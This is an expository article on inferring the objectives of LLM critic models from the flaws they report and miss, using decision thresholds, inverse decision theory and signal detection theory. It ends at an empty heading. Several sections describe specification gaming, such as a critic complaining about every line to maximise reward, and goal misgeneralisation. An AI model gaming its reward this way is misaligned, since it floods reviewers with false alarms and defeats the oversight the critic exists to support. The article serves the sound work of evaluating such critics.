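# Inferring what trained critic models optimise from the flaws they report and miss

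## Critics, kinds of flaw, and three senses of a critic's objective

A critic is a language model that developers train or prompt to report flaws in code or text. It receives a task and an attempt at it, such as a request for a Python function and the function written in response, or a scientific manuscript. It then writes a critique, usually a handful of comments, each identifying an alleged flaw in a specific line or quoted passage. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes the best-known example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI uses to review ChatGPT's code. The generator is the model or person whose work the critic reviews, and the judge is the model or person that reads the critique and decides what to believe or reward.

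Models now write more than people can check, which is one reason developers build critics. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one software company whose technology chief had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and only about a fifth still received a written comment from a person. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so the shift is probably milder elsewhere. Scientific publishing is under similar pressure. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, note that the AI conference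 AAAI-26 ran AI reviewers on all 22,977 submissions to its main track.

The other part is difficulty. Companies train assistants partly on human ratings of their answers, and McAleese and colleagues expect that as models improve, even seasoned experts will lose the ability to rate those answers reliably. If the ratings contain systematic mistakes, the assistant learns to give answers that raters wrongly favour. A critic might prevent this by pointing the rater to bugs. In either use, a person normally makes the decision. For example, the tool in Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* looks for bugs, tries to filter out false ones and ranks the rest by severity, but it does not approve pull requests.

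### How developers train a critic

Training often starts with supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate good critiques of sample pieces of work. If all the samples are flawed, the model learns to treat all work as flawed. Imitation also limits the model to the skill of whoever wrote the critiques, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model writes its own critiques, each critique receives a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring critiques more likely.

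People are too slow to score every attempt, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. McAleese and colleagues sampled several critiques of the same answer, had contractors rate them, trained a reward model on the overall ratings, and then trained the critic to score well with the reward model. This trains the critic to raise the predicted rating of its critiques, which can differ from the rating a person would give, and that person can also be wrong about whether the bug is real.

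For some tasks, a program can compute the reward without a rater. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model is first trained on supervised examples, then must either declare a short Python function CORRECT or supply a counterexample, meaning an input on which the function misbehaves. Software runs that input through the function and through a reference version known to be sound. A counterexample that exposes a real bug receives a reward of *r*, the answer CORRECT receives 0.3 whether or not the function has a bug, and any other output receives nothing.

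### The four entries of an error record

Suppose someone asks a generator for a function that averages the last *n* readings of a sensor, and the generator returns these ten lines.

```python
def mean_of_last(readings, n):
    # Mean of the last n readings; None marks a missing reading.
    # Returns None if there is nothing to average.
    total, count = 0, 0
    l = len(readings)
    for i in range(max(0, l - n), l - 1):
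        if readings[i]:
            total += readings[i]
            count += 1
    return total / count if count else None
```

A critic reads the request and the code and makes three comments. In the first, it reports that the loop on line 6 stops one step early, so the newest reading never enters the average. This is correct, because Python's `range` leaves out its end point, and the line should end in `l` rather than `l - 1`. Reporting a real flaw like this counts as a hit.

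Its second comment is a false warning that line 10 will divide by zero if every reading is missing. In that case, the condition at the end of the line makes the function return `None` instead of dividing, which can be confirmed by running it on a list of missing readings. A reported flaw that does not exist is called a hallucinated flaw.

The third comment is a complaint about the variable name `l` on line 5, which is easy to misread as the digit 1. The complaint is correct, but a better name wouldn't change what the function does, and nobody is likely to be misled in ten lines of code. The comment is therefore a nitpick, meaning a reported flaw that exists but is too minor to be worth the reader's attention.

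The critic does not report a bug in line 7. Python treats 0 as false, so the test that should skip missing readings also discards genuine readings of zero. A missed flaw is a real flaw that the critic does not report. It can do more harm than its absence from the critique suggests, because fixing only the reported flaws can make the result less accurate. For the readings 6, 0, missing and 9, the correct average is 5, but the function returns 6. If a programmer follows the critique and repairs only line 6, the function returns 7.5.

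An error record is the tally of these entries over many pieces of work, broken down by kind of flaw. Missed flaws are the hardest to count because the critique doesn't mention them, so somebody has to know about them from another source. Researchers therefore often rely on planted flaws, which they or their contractors insert into the work. The following record, with invented numbers, covers a critic's reviews of a hundred programs.

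| Kind of flaw | Real, reported | Real, missed | Hallucinated | Nitpicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 24 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Security holes | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Style and naming | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| All | 30 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. The critic reported 30 of the 40 real flaws, so its recall is 75%. Recall is higher for wrong results (24 of 28, or 86%) than for security holes (6 of 12, or 50%).

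Precision is the share of reports that are real flaws. Of the critic's 50 reports, 30 are substantial and 12 are nitpicks. Precision is 60% if only the substantial reports count as real, and 84% if the nitpicks count too, since each of them points at something that exists. Either count is valid, but a precision figure means little until the reader knows whether it includes nitpicks. Recall has a related problem. The zero under missed flaws of style reflects a decision not to count trivial flaws that the critic left alone, and a stricter reader could find dozens.

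### Errors of fact and judgements of value

A hallucinated flaw and a nitpick both waste the reader's time, but they are different failures. A hallucinated flaw is a false claim about the program, such as a report that line 10 can divide by zero when it can't, and we can check it by running the program. Whether a nitpick about the name `l` is worth reporting depends on who will read the code, for what purpose, and how busy they are.

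Kim and colleagues had experts grade criticisms of scientific papers in this order. An expert first decides whether a criticism is correct, meaning that the issue exists in the paper and the reviewer has stated it clearly. The expert then grades only the correct criticisms for significance, on a scale that runs down to items better left out of the review. Programmers have long made a similar distinction. For example, Google's guide for code reviewers suggests the label "Nit" for minor things that the author technically should do but that won't matter much.

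The subject of a comment does not determine which kind of flaw it reports. Style is a normal part of code review. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists style issues beside unclear logic and potential bugs among the things reviewers raise. A misleading name in a library that thousands of programmers use may be well worth a comment.

The value judgement can be made fairly exact. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for what they want from the findings of OpenAI's deployed code reviewer. In words, the value of showing a finding is

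P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The first term is the trouble that the finding saves the programmer if it is right. The second is the time the programmer takes to check it, whether or not it is right, and the third is the damage from a false alarm. If a comment is certainly correct, the third term is zero. Suppose the bad variable name would delay future readers by ten seconds in total, and the comment about it takes a minute to read and weigh. The comment then wastes a net fifty seconds, although it is true. On this account, a nitpick is a true finding that saves less time than it takes to check. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook. The complaint about line 10, by contrast, loses value because there is nothing to fix and it may lead a programmer to add an unnecessary guard.

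Some comments are hard to classify. One sample critique from McAleese and colleagues concerns a function that opens a file for reading only. The critic correctly reports that this prevents writing to the file, but adds that it could create vulnerabilities, which is a stretch because the request never asked for write access. A rater has to decide whether this is an overblown nitpick or a hallucinated flaw with a true remark attached. Error records contain many such decisions, so two careful raters can produce somewhat different records from the same critiques.

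Nitpicks and hallucinated flaws support different inferences about how a critic was trained. Many nitpicks suggest that training gave some reward for small true complaints, or at least did not penalise them. Hallucinated flaws are more ambiguous, because the model may misread code, or training may have rewarded it for alleging flaws whether or not they were real.

### What the makers want, what training rewards, what the critic learns

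The phrase "the critic's objective" can mean three things. The intended objective is what the critic's makers want it to achieve, for example the formula above, or just "help our programmers ship fewer bugs". The training reward is the score that training raised. The learned objective is the goal that best predicts the critic's reports, including in conditions unlike its training. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) make much the same distinctions for machine learning in general, between an ideal specification, a design specification (the proxy that the designers write down) and a revealed specification (the system's observed behaviour in use).

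Even the intended objective depends on how the critic will be used. Trębacz and colleagues point out that it is acceptable for a checker that scores code during a model's training to be over-sensitive, because catching mistakes matters more there than avoiding false alarms. Avoiding false alarms matters more for a reviewer that comments on people's daily work, because programmers who find it noisy will stop using it. The same error record could therefore meet the objective for one use but not the other.

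A critic can earn the maximum training reward without doing what its developers want. Suppose they want reviews that save programmers time, so they plant one flaw in each training program and give the critic a reward of 1 if its critique mentions that flaw and 0 otherwise. A critic that complains about every line always gets the full reward. On the ten-line function, it would catch both real bugs, for a recall of 100%, but its other eight complaints would be false or trivial, for a precision of 20%. Programmers would soon stop reading such reviews. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call this specification gaming, which they define as behaviour that meets the literal terms of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their everyday example is a student who copies the right answers to the homework instead of learning the material.

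The makers can patch the reward, but a patch may leave another gap. The reward in *Honesty Is a Race* discourages blanket complaining, because a critic that complains about a sound program gets nothing instead of the 0.3 it would get for answering CORRECT. But the critic also gets 0.3 for answering CORRECT when the program has a bug, and a code reviewer shouldn't be rewarded equally for right and wrong approvals.

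The learned objective and the training reward often predict the same behaviour, but they can differ. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training, so only a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors would show which objective the agent had learned. The agent could learn the wrong one even though the reward matches what the designers want. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) uses the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where a system stays competent in a new setting but uses that competence to pursue the wrong goal.

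The same could happen to a critic. If all the planted flaws in its training were hasty edits to otherwise tidy code, "report what makes the program give wrong results" and "report what looks out of place" would pick out nearly the same lines. Only the first objective would pick out a bug written in the same neat style as the code around it.

### What it means to say that a critic optimises something

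Here, saying that a critic optimises a goal means that the goal predicts its behaviour better than rival goals do. It is not a claim about the model's inner workings. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through possible outputs for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By that definition, a bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because the optimising was done by the person who designed it. We cannot tell from a critic's error record alone whether it contains such a search. The sense needed here is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues call the behavioural objective, which is the objective a system's behaviour appears to serve.

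MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this sense into a measurement. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we may ascribe goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Guessing the mouse's next move at random gives an average log-probability of −0.69, the natural logarithm of one half. Assuming that the mouse wants cheese but sometimes errs gives −0.50 at best. The difference, 0.19, measures how goal-directed the mouse is towards cheese. It would be 0.69 for a mouse that never erred and 0 for one that moved at random. For a critic, the moves are decisions to report or stay silent, and the candidate goals include "report whatever breaks the program" and "report whatever a rater will find impressive".

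Two features of this approach also apply to critics. First, doubling every payoff in a goal, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the measure unchanged. Behaviour can therefore reveal at most how a critic trades one outcome against another, such as how many false alarms it accepts for one extra bug caught, and not the absolute value of either. Second, a goal can be made to fit any behaviour. As Hubinger and colleagues observe, any object, even a bottle cap, "optimises" the goal of doing exactly what it does. Such a goal fits every past observation but is useless, so the definition of the learned objective requires a goal to predict behaviour in conditions unlike training, on cases that were not used to choose it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, in which case a critic might have no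 objective to find.

People who use a critic often know little about the reward used to train it. Its makers know the reward, but they can't tell from that alone what the critic learned. Both can collect an error record, so the question is what can be concluded about the learned objective from that record alone.

The model's failure to report the flaw on line 7 could have any of three causes, and we can't tell which from the missed flaw alone. The model may not understand how Python treats zero. It may have judged a bug there fairly likely, but not likely enough to report after training that punished false alarms. Or its training may never have rewarded it for reporting flaws of that kind.

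## Inferring the price of a false alarm from what a critic reports

A critic that assigns some probability to a bug but doesn't report it behaves as though false alarms carried a penalty, and the omission is evidence of how large that penalty is. Medical statisticians have inferred such penalties from doctors' decisions, and their method also applies to critics. The method needs a rule relating decisions to penalties, which follows from the formula for OpenAI's code reviewer in a few lines of algebra.

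### When a comment is worth making

Write p for the probability that a finding is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm. The formula from Trębacz and colleagues then becomes

pS − V − (1 − p)F.

Silence has a value of zero, because it leaves the programmer where they would have been without the critic. A comment is therefore worth making when the expression is positive. Gathering the terms in p gives p(S + F) > V + F, so the critic should report a suspected flaw when p exceeds

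q* = (V + F) / (S + F).

Suppose an unreported bug will waste 10 minutes of the programmer's time, checking a comment takes 1 minute, and a false alarm wastes another 3 minutes on an unnecessary fix. Then the reporting threshold is q* = (1 + 3)/(10 + 3) = 4/13, or about 0.31. If the bug is 50% likely, reporting it saves 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5 minutes on average. If it is 20% likely, reporting it wastes 1.4 minutes on average.

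With these penalties, the critic should report some bugs that probably don't exist. More than two in three suspicions just above the threshold will be false, but reporting them still saves time overall. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. So a few hallucinated flaws in an error record don't show that training went wrong, since a critic that followed the intended objective perfectly would also produce some.

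For a nitpick that would waste only half a minute, q* = 4/3.5, or about 1.14. No probability exceeds 1, so the critic should never report the flaw, however probable it is. The same is true whenever S is smaller than V. Elkan states the general condition: if one option is at least as good as another whatever the truth turns out to be, there is never a reason to choose the other.

The threshold also depends on who reads the findings. If a false alarm does as much harm as losing 10 minutes instead of 3, because it makes programmers distrust the tool, q* rises to 11/20, or 0.55. Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in their deployed reviewer for a similar reason. If a program reads the findings instead, checking them may take very little time and false alarms may do very little harm. With V = 0.1 and F = 0.4, q* is below 0.05.

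### Four costs and one number

Decision theorists usually write a choice like this as a table of costs. For the 10-minute bug, the costs in minutes are:

| | The flaw is real | There is no flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reports it | 1 | 4 |
| Critic stays silent | 10 | 0 |

All four entries must use the same baseline. Elkan found a mistake of this kind in a well-known data set on bank loans. Its cost table charges the bank for refusing a good customer but not for refusing a bad one, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. A similar mistake with a critic would be to count the 10 minutes saved as a benefit of reporting a bug and also count 10 minutes lost when the critic misses it. That counts the bug twice and lowers the threshold from 4/13 to 4/23.

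Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove that the best decisions depend on only one number calculated from such a table of losses. Any table is equivalent to a simpler one in which right decisions have zero loss, a false alarm has loss c, and a missed flaw has loss 1 − c. The value of c is the loss for a false alarm minus the loss for correct silence, divided by the total loss for both mistakes minus the total loss for both right decisions. Here c = (4 − 0)/(4 + 10 − 0 − 1) = 4/13. The average loss under the original table is a fixed multiple of the average loss under the simple one, plus a constant, so the same decisions minimise both. A second lemma shows that the best rule is to report whenever p is at least c, so c is the same as q*.

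In the simple table, the loss is 4/13 for a false alarm and 9/13 for a missed flaw. Their ratio, 4 to 9, equals the odds at the threshold. A false alarm loses V + F = 4 minutes, while a correct report gains S − V = 9 minutes after subtracting the time spent checking it. A false alarm therefore loses 4/9 as much time as catching a bug gains, so a programmer who accepts these values should tolerate a little over two false alarms for one more bug caught.

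Doctors have used the same rule for decades. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) takes it from a 1980 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, in which the threshold for treating a patient is harm/(harm + benefit). *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives an example of inferring the relative harm of the two errors from the threshold. If a man would have a biopsy for prostate cancer when his risk is 20% or more, but not when it is lower, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

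### Working back from decisions to prices

Inverse decision theory generalises the inference from the man's choice to his view of the harms. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006) developed it for medicine in *Inverse decision theory*. Medical researchers can often estimate how likely a disease is and how reliable a test is, but find it hard to put patients' health and economic costs on one scale. If doctors agree on a treatment, researchers can instead work out which losses would make that treatment the best choice.

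Davies, Cox and colleagues (2007) describe two uses for the result in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*. If the doctors' rule is optimal, the method gives information about the losses behind it. If it is not, the method gives the losses that would make it optimal, and people can judge whether those losses are reasonable. Both papers examined the standard of care for precancerous lesions of the cervix. Swartz and colleagues found evidence in its favour, but Davies and colleagues concluded that it was probably not optimal and that doctors should confirm every positive smear test with a biopsy. The conclusion seems to depend on the details of the analysis.

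Judging whether the implied losses are reasonable is especially useful for critics, because we can do it without assuming that the critic weighs losses at all. Suppose a critic reports every possible flaw that is at least 5% likely to be real. The odds at 5% are 1 to 19, so the critic behaves as though catching one more bug were worth 19 false alarms. If its users would accept only two or three false alarms per extra bug, the critic is not pursuing the intended objective, however it decides what to report.

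Laidlaw and Russell worked out how much an observer can learn in this way. They consider someone who repeatedly receives information and makes a yes-or-no decision, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The observer knows the probability that "yes" is right in each case, given that information. The observer can then order the cases by this probability and look for the point where the decisions change from no to yes.

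For example, suppose a critic reports flaws with probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.95, but does not report flaws with probabilities of 0.02, 0.15 and 0.29. Its threshold is between 0.29 and 0.33, so the price of a false alarm is between 0.41 and 0.49 times the net gain from a catch. If the observer had seen only the cases at 0.02 and 0.95, the threshold could be anywhere between them, and the price could be anywhere from 1/49 of the gain to 19 times the gain.

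The number of decisions needed therefore depends on how many of them are close to the threshold. To estimate the threshold to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, Laidlaw and Russell show that

ln(2/δ) / (dε)

decisions are enough, where d is the density of cases around the threshold. The proof is short. The estimate is good enough once the sample includes one case within ε above the threshold and one within ε below it. Each new case has a chance of at least dε of falling in the upper band, and the same for the lower, so the chance of still having an empty band shrinks exponentially as cases accumulate. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then d = 1, and 74 decisions give an estimate within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If few cases are borderline and d = 0.1, the same estimate takes 738. No other method can do much better, because the smallest number that any method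 needs has the same form and differs only by a constant factor.

If every case is clear-cut, d is zero and no amount of data is enough to estimate the threshold. For any method, there is some true threshold that it gets badly wrong at least half the time. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine this traveller, so we can't learn from the decision how anyone weighs freedom against public health. People may disagree about a traveller with symptoms and no test result, and we can infer their priorities from those disagreements.

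If researchers plant a bug that any competent critic would be sure about, such as a deleted return statement, they learn whether the critic can find bugs but almost nothing about how many false alarms it accepts to find them. A critic that catches every blatant bug and never complains about plainly sound code could have nearly any threshold for reporting a flaw. Borderline flaws, which are the hardest for a critic to decide, are more informative because whether a critic reports them depends more on how heavily it weighs false alarms.

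Even two decisions can tell us about a critic's threshold if we know the probability it assigned to each flaw. In the ten-line function from the previous section, the critic reported a division by zero that could not happen and missed the real bug on line 7. If it assigned the division by zero a probability of 40% and the bug on line 7 a probability of 25%, its threshold is between the two. If it assigned the division by zero only 10% and the bug still 25%, no single threshold fits, because it reported the flaw it considered less likely and not the other. Either it weighs false alarms and misses differently for the two flaws, or it isn't following a threshold at all.

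### Different prices, same threshold

Even a perfectly measured threshold doesn't determine S, V and F separately. Suppose a critic's training gave it S = 9, V = 0 and F = 4, instead of 10, 1 and 3. The threshold is still (0 + 4)/(9 + 4) = 4/13. In both cases a catch gains a net 9 minutes and a false alarm loses 4, so every possible outcome has the same net value. Doubling S, V and F doesn't change the threshold either, so *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), which infers costs from language models' decisions about which patients to refer as emergencies, reports only ratios of costs.

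Separating the burden of checking comments from the harm done by false alarms matters to someone who wants to improve the reviews. If the critic attached a failing test to each comment, programmers could check it faster, which would lower V. That should make more comments worthwhile if checking was the main burden, but would change little if false alarms did most of the harm.

An observer can use flaws of different severity to tell the two sets of prices apart, provided the observer knows how much worse one flaw is than another. The table below gives the thresholds for both sets when S is multiplied by a known factor and V and F stay the same.

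| Severity of the flaw | Threshold if S = 10, V = 1, F = 3 | Threshold if S = 9, V = 0, F = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as bad | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| As bad | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Half as bad | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| A quarter as bad | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| A twentieth as bad | Never report | 0.90 |

For serious bugs the thresholds are so close that it would take thousands of decisions to tell them apart, but for trivial flaws they differ widely. When a flaw is certain, F no longer matters and the rule becomes "report if S is greater than V". An observer can therefore find V by showing the critic a series of certain flaws, each less important than the last, and noting the value of S at which it stops reporting them. The threshold q* for one more serious flaw then gives F = (q*S − V)/(1 − q*). For the 10-minute bug this is (40/13 − 1)/(9/13) = 3, as it should be.

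Nitpicks are an exception to the rule that clear cases are no evidence of what a critic optimises. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the right decision always has a lower loss than the wrong one. This assumption fails when a flaw is so trivial that reporting it has a higher loss than ignoring it, even if the critic is sure the flaw is real. A critic that reports every trivial flaw it is sure of behaves as though taking up the reader's time added nothing to the loss.

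The number of false alarms a critic accepts per flaw caught may also differ between kinds of flaw for reasons other than severity. Laidlaw and Russell split decisions into groups and estimate a threshold for each. They suggest using this method to check whether a doctor applies different standards to patients with and without insurance. One could use it to compare how a critic treats security holes and wrong results. If the critic reports possible security holes when their probability is at least 10%, and possible wrong results when it is at least 40%, it accepts up to nine false alarms to catch one more security hole, but only one and a half to catch one more wrong result.

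A critic that can run code makes further decisions, such as whether to test a suspicion before reporting it. Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, extend the inference to decision makers who choose which tests to order and when to stop. Their model has separate weights for each kind of mistake, for missing a deadline and for using each test. In this model, a critic that runs a test before every comment, however minor, would be giving little weight to computing time and a lot to being wrong. The extra decisions provide more evidence, but there are also more weights to estimate.

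### What the inference assumes

The method requires that we know the critic's probabilities, that the critic acts optimally on them, and that it weighs false alarms against missed flaws the same way in every case. Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer and the decision maker both know the true probabilities, but acknowledge that in practice an observer rarely does.

The critic's own probabilities may also be wrong. Suppose half of the programs in its training had a certain bug, but only a tenth of the programs it now reviews do. Elkan gives a general formula for correcting probabilities after such a change. Here, the odds fall by a factor of nine, so a bug that the critic still considers 80% likely (odds of 4 to 1) has true odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13. If the critic reports only bugs it considers at least 80% likely, it acts as though the penalty for a false alarm were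 four times the gain from a catch. An observer who uses the true frequencies would estimate the penalty at 4/9 of the gain, nine times too low.

One solution is for experimenters to set the probabilities themselves. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a study of code review by language models, uses cards that read either "warning" or "clear" and are known to be correct 55%, 80% or 95% of the time. The experimenters also vary how common defects are and the penalty for accepting a bad change. If a tenth of changes are defective and a card that is correct 80% of the time reads "warning", the odds of a defect are 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, and the probability is 4/13. Experimenters can change these numbers to place cases on either side of any threshold. But a model that handles such cards well might still behave differently when it has to estimate the probability of a defect from the code itself.

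Another solution is to measure the model's confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions and calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. They then repeated the questions and let it abstain. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer and to abstain. By the threshold rule, this means it acted as if a wrong answer were more than three times as bad as a right answer was good. However, they had instructed the model that it was better to be safe than sorry, so this ratio reflects the prompt as well as the model.

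The experiment also gives some support for a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues raised or lowered the internal signals associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. The model abstained from 7% of questions at the highest setting and 66.5% at the lowest, which is good evidence that confidence affects the decision and doesn't just accompany it. But the threshold in GPT-4o was gradual, since 10 more points of confidence reduced the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points. The confidence that models expressed in words also helped to predict when they would abstain, even after controlling for the calculated confidence, so neither measure fully captures the probability that a model acts on.

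The evidence that models act optimally is much weaker. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models that they would earn one point for a right answer, lose λ points for a wrong answer and get nothing for abstaining. Here S = 1, V = 0 and F = λ, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% when the penalty is 100. The models still answered nearly everything. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, the ten models' decisions agreed with the rule between 12% and 62% of the time. All ten would have scored higher if a simple program had applied the rule to their stated confidence.

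This shows that models often ignore prices given in a prompt. Training could still give a critic a stable threshold, which is all the inference requires, and the models' stated confidence may not have been the confidence they acted on. Still, a price inferred from a critic's decisions may describe a habit that would not change if the costs did. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* estimates a model's cost ratio, then counts how often the model's decisions agree with the threshold that ratio implies, given the model's own probabilities. This check is useful because low agreement means that no single price describes the behaviour.

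Asking the model how heavily it weighs false alarms against missed flaws is a poor substitute for inferring this from its reports. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the relative weights that models claim to give different errors with those implied by their decisions, and finds that the claims are often inaccurate.

The price of a false alarm also needs to be stable. Trębacz and colleagues can trade their reviewer's precision against its recall by changing its instructions, from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Any threshold therefore applies to one set of instructions. The price may also rise during a review if each false alarm makes the programmer less willing to read the next comment. An observer who pools cases with different prices will find that the critic reports some suspected flaws that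 are 25% likely to be real and ignores others that are equally likely, which is easy to mistake for randomness.

### Critics that fall short of the best decision

Laidlaw and Russell show that the inference can survive some kinds of imperfection. Suppose the emergency doctor uses only blood pressure and heart rate, but makes the best decisions possible with those two facts. An observer who knows this can recalculate each probability from them alone. The threshold then appears as before, and the observer needs no more decisions to find it. The main technical condition is that changing how much each type of error counts must push all the affected decisions in the same direction.

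Many critics are limited in a similar way. According to Trębacz and colleagues, most earlier attempts at automated code review gave the model only the changed lines and perhaps some surrounding code. Suppose those lines appear to have a 40% chance of crashing on empty input, but another file ensures that the input is never empty. If the critic reports the flaw, an observer who has read both files would know that it isn't real, and might conclude that the critic's training did not penalise false alarms. But from what the critic could see, the chance was 40%, so its report is consistent with a threshold of 4/13.

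The task is harder if the observer doesn't know what the critic ignores. The number of decisions needed can grow with the square of the precision, so halving the error can take four times as many, and it also grows with the variety of rules the critic might be using. Sometimes no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell construct a case with two pieces of evidence that always point the same way. One decision maker uses only the first piece and has a threshold of 2/5, while the other uses only the second and has a threshold of 3/5. They make the same decision every time, even though the first considers missed flaws worse than false alarms and the second considers false alarms worse.

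Knowing that a critic is nearly optimal is also not enough. Laidlaw and Russell prove that if a decision maker's average loss is only close to the minimum, the threshold may be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. This is because mistakes near the threshold add very little to the average loss. With the prices for the 10-minute bug, the value of a report is 13p − 4 minutes. Reporting a flaw that is 28% likely wastes about 22 seconds on average, while reporting one that is 5% likely wastes more than three minutes. Training on a reward with these prices would presumably correct the second mistake much sooner than the first. The reward therefore puts the least pressure on getting borderline decisions right, though these reveal the most about a critic's prices.

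This inference applies only to flaws that the critic at least suspects. If it gave the bug on line 7 a probability of 2% because it does not understand how Python treats zero, it would not have reported the bug under almost any weighting of false alarms against missed flaws. The miss is then evidence about its ability rather than about that weighting.

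## Telling flaws a critic cannot detect from flaws it does not report

A single critique doesn't show whether the critic failed to detect a flaw or detected it and didn't report it. Over many programs, though, false alarms on sound code can help distinguish the two. A critic that reports flaws only on strong evidence will rarely raise a false alarm, whereas one that can't recognise bugs may raise many. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, gives one number for the ability to detect flaws and another for the tendency to report them.

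### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a critic labels each program either "flawed" or "sound". The theory assumes that the evidence for a flaw that the critic gets from reading a program can be treated as one number, x. Some sound programs look suspicious and some flawed ones look fine, so x varies within each group. In the simplest version, x follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, but the curve for flawed programs is centred on a higher value. The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d' = 0 the curves coincide and the critic can only guess, while at d' = 3 they overlap very little.

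The critic answers "flawed" whenever x is above a cut-off, k. The hit rate H, or recall, is the share of flawed programs above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate FA is the share of sound programs above it. Raising the cut-off lowers both rates. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer can adjust the cut-off to suit the payoffs for hits and false alarms. The cut-off can therefore provide some evidence about the critic's objective.

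To recover d' and the cut-off from the two rates, put the peak for sound programs at 0 and the peak for flawed programs at d'. Write z(p) for the point, in standard deviations from the average, that has a share p of a bell curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. Then z(FA) = −k and z(H) = d' − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cut-off:

d' = z(H) − z(FA).

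The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks, or k − d'/2. In terms of the two rates, this is

c = −(z(H) + z(FA))/2.

A positive c means the critic is biased towards reporting no flaw, and a negative c means the opposite. At c = 0, it misses flawed programs at the same rate as it wrongly flags sound ones.

The false-alarm rate is the share of sound programs in which the critic reports a flaw, not the share of its reports that are false. Nobody can calculate it from a test set in which every program has a planted flaw. Such a test measures recall, but can't show whether a critic with low recall fails to detect the flaws or detects them and doesn't report them.

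### Three critics

Consider three critics that review the same mixture of flawed and sound programs.

| Critic | Hits | Misses | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 40% | 7.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |

For B, z(H) is 0.25 and z(FA) is −1.43, so d' = 0.25 + 1.43 = 1.68 and c = −(0.25 − 1.43)/2 = 0.59.

B and C miss the same share of flaws for different reasons. B distinguishes flawed programs from sound ones as well as A does, but needs more evidence before it reports a flaw. If its criterion fell to 0, its hit and false-alarm rates would match A's, so half of its misses are due to its high criterion. C has a neutral criterion but poor sensitivity. It could match A's 80% hit rate only by flagging 63% of sound programs, and if it raised as few false alarms as B, it would catch only 18% of flaws. Retraining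 B to report flaws on less evidence would make it a better critic for anyone who can tolerate the extra false alarms, whereas C needs to get better at recognising bugs.

This analysis divides misses in bulk. It can't tell us whether B missed any particular bug because it was reluctant.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures sensitivity without a cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed program gives the critic more evidence of a flaw than a randomly chosen sound one. A critic that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. In this model, A and B have an AUC of 0.88, and C has 0.64.

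### From the criterion to the price of a false alarm

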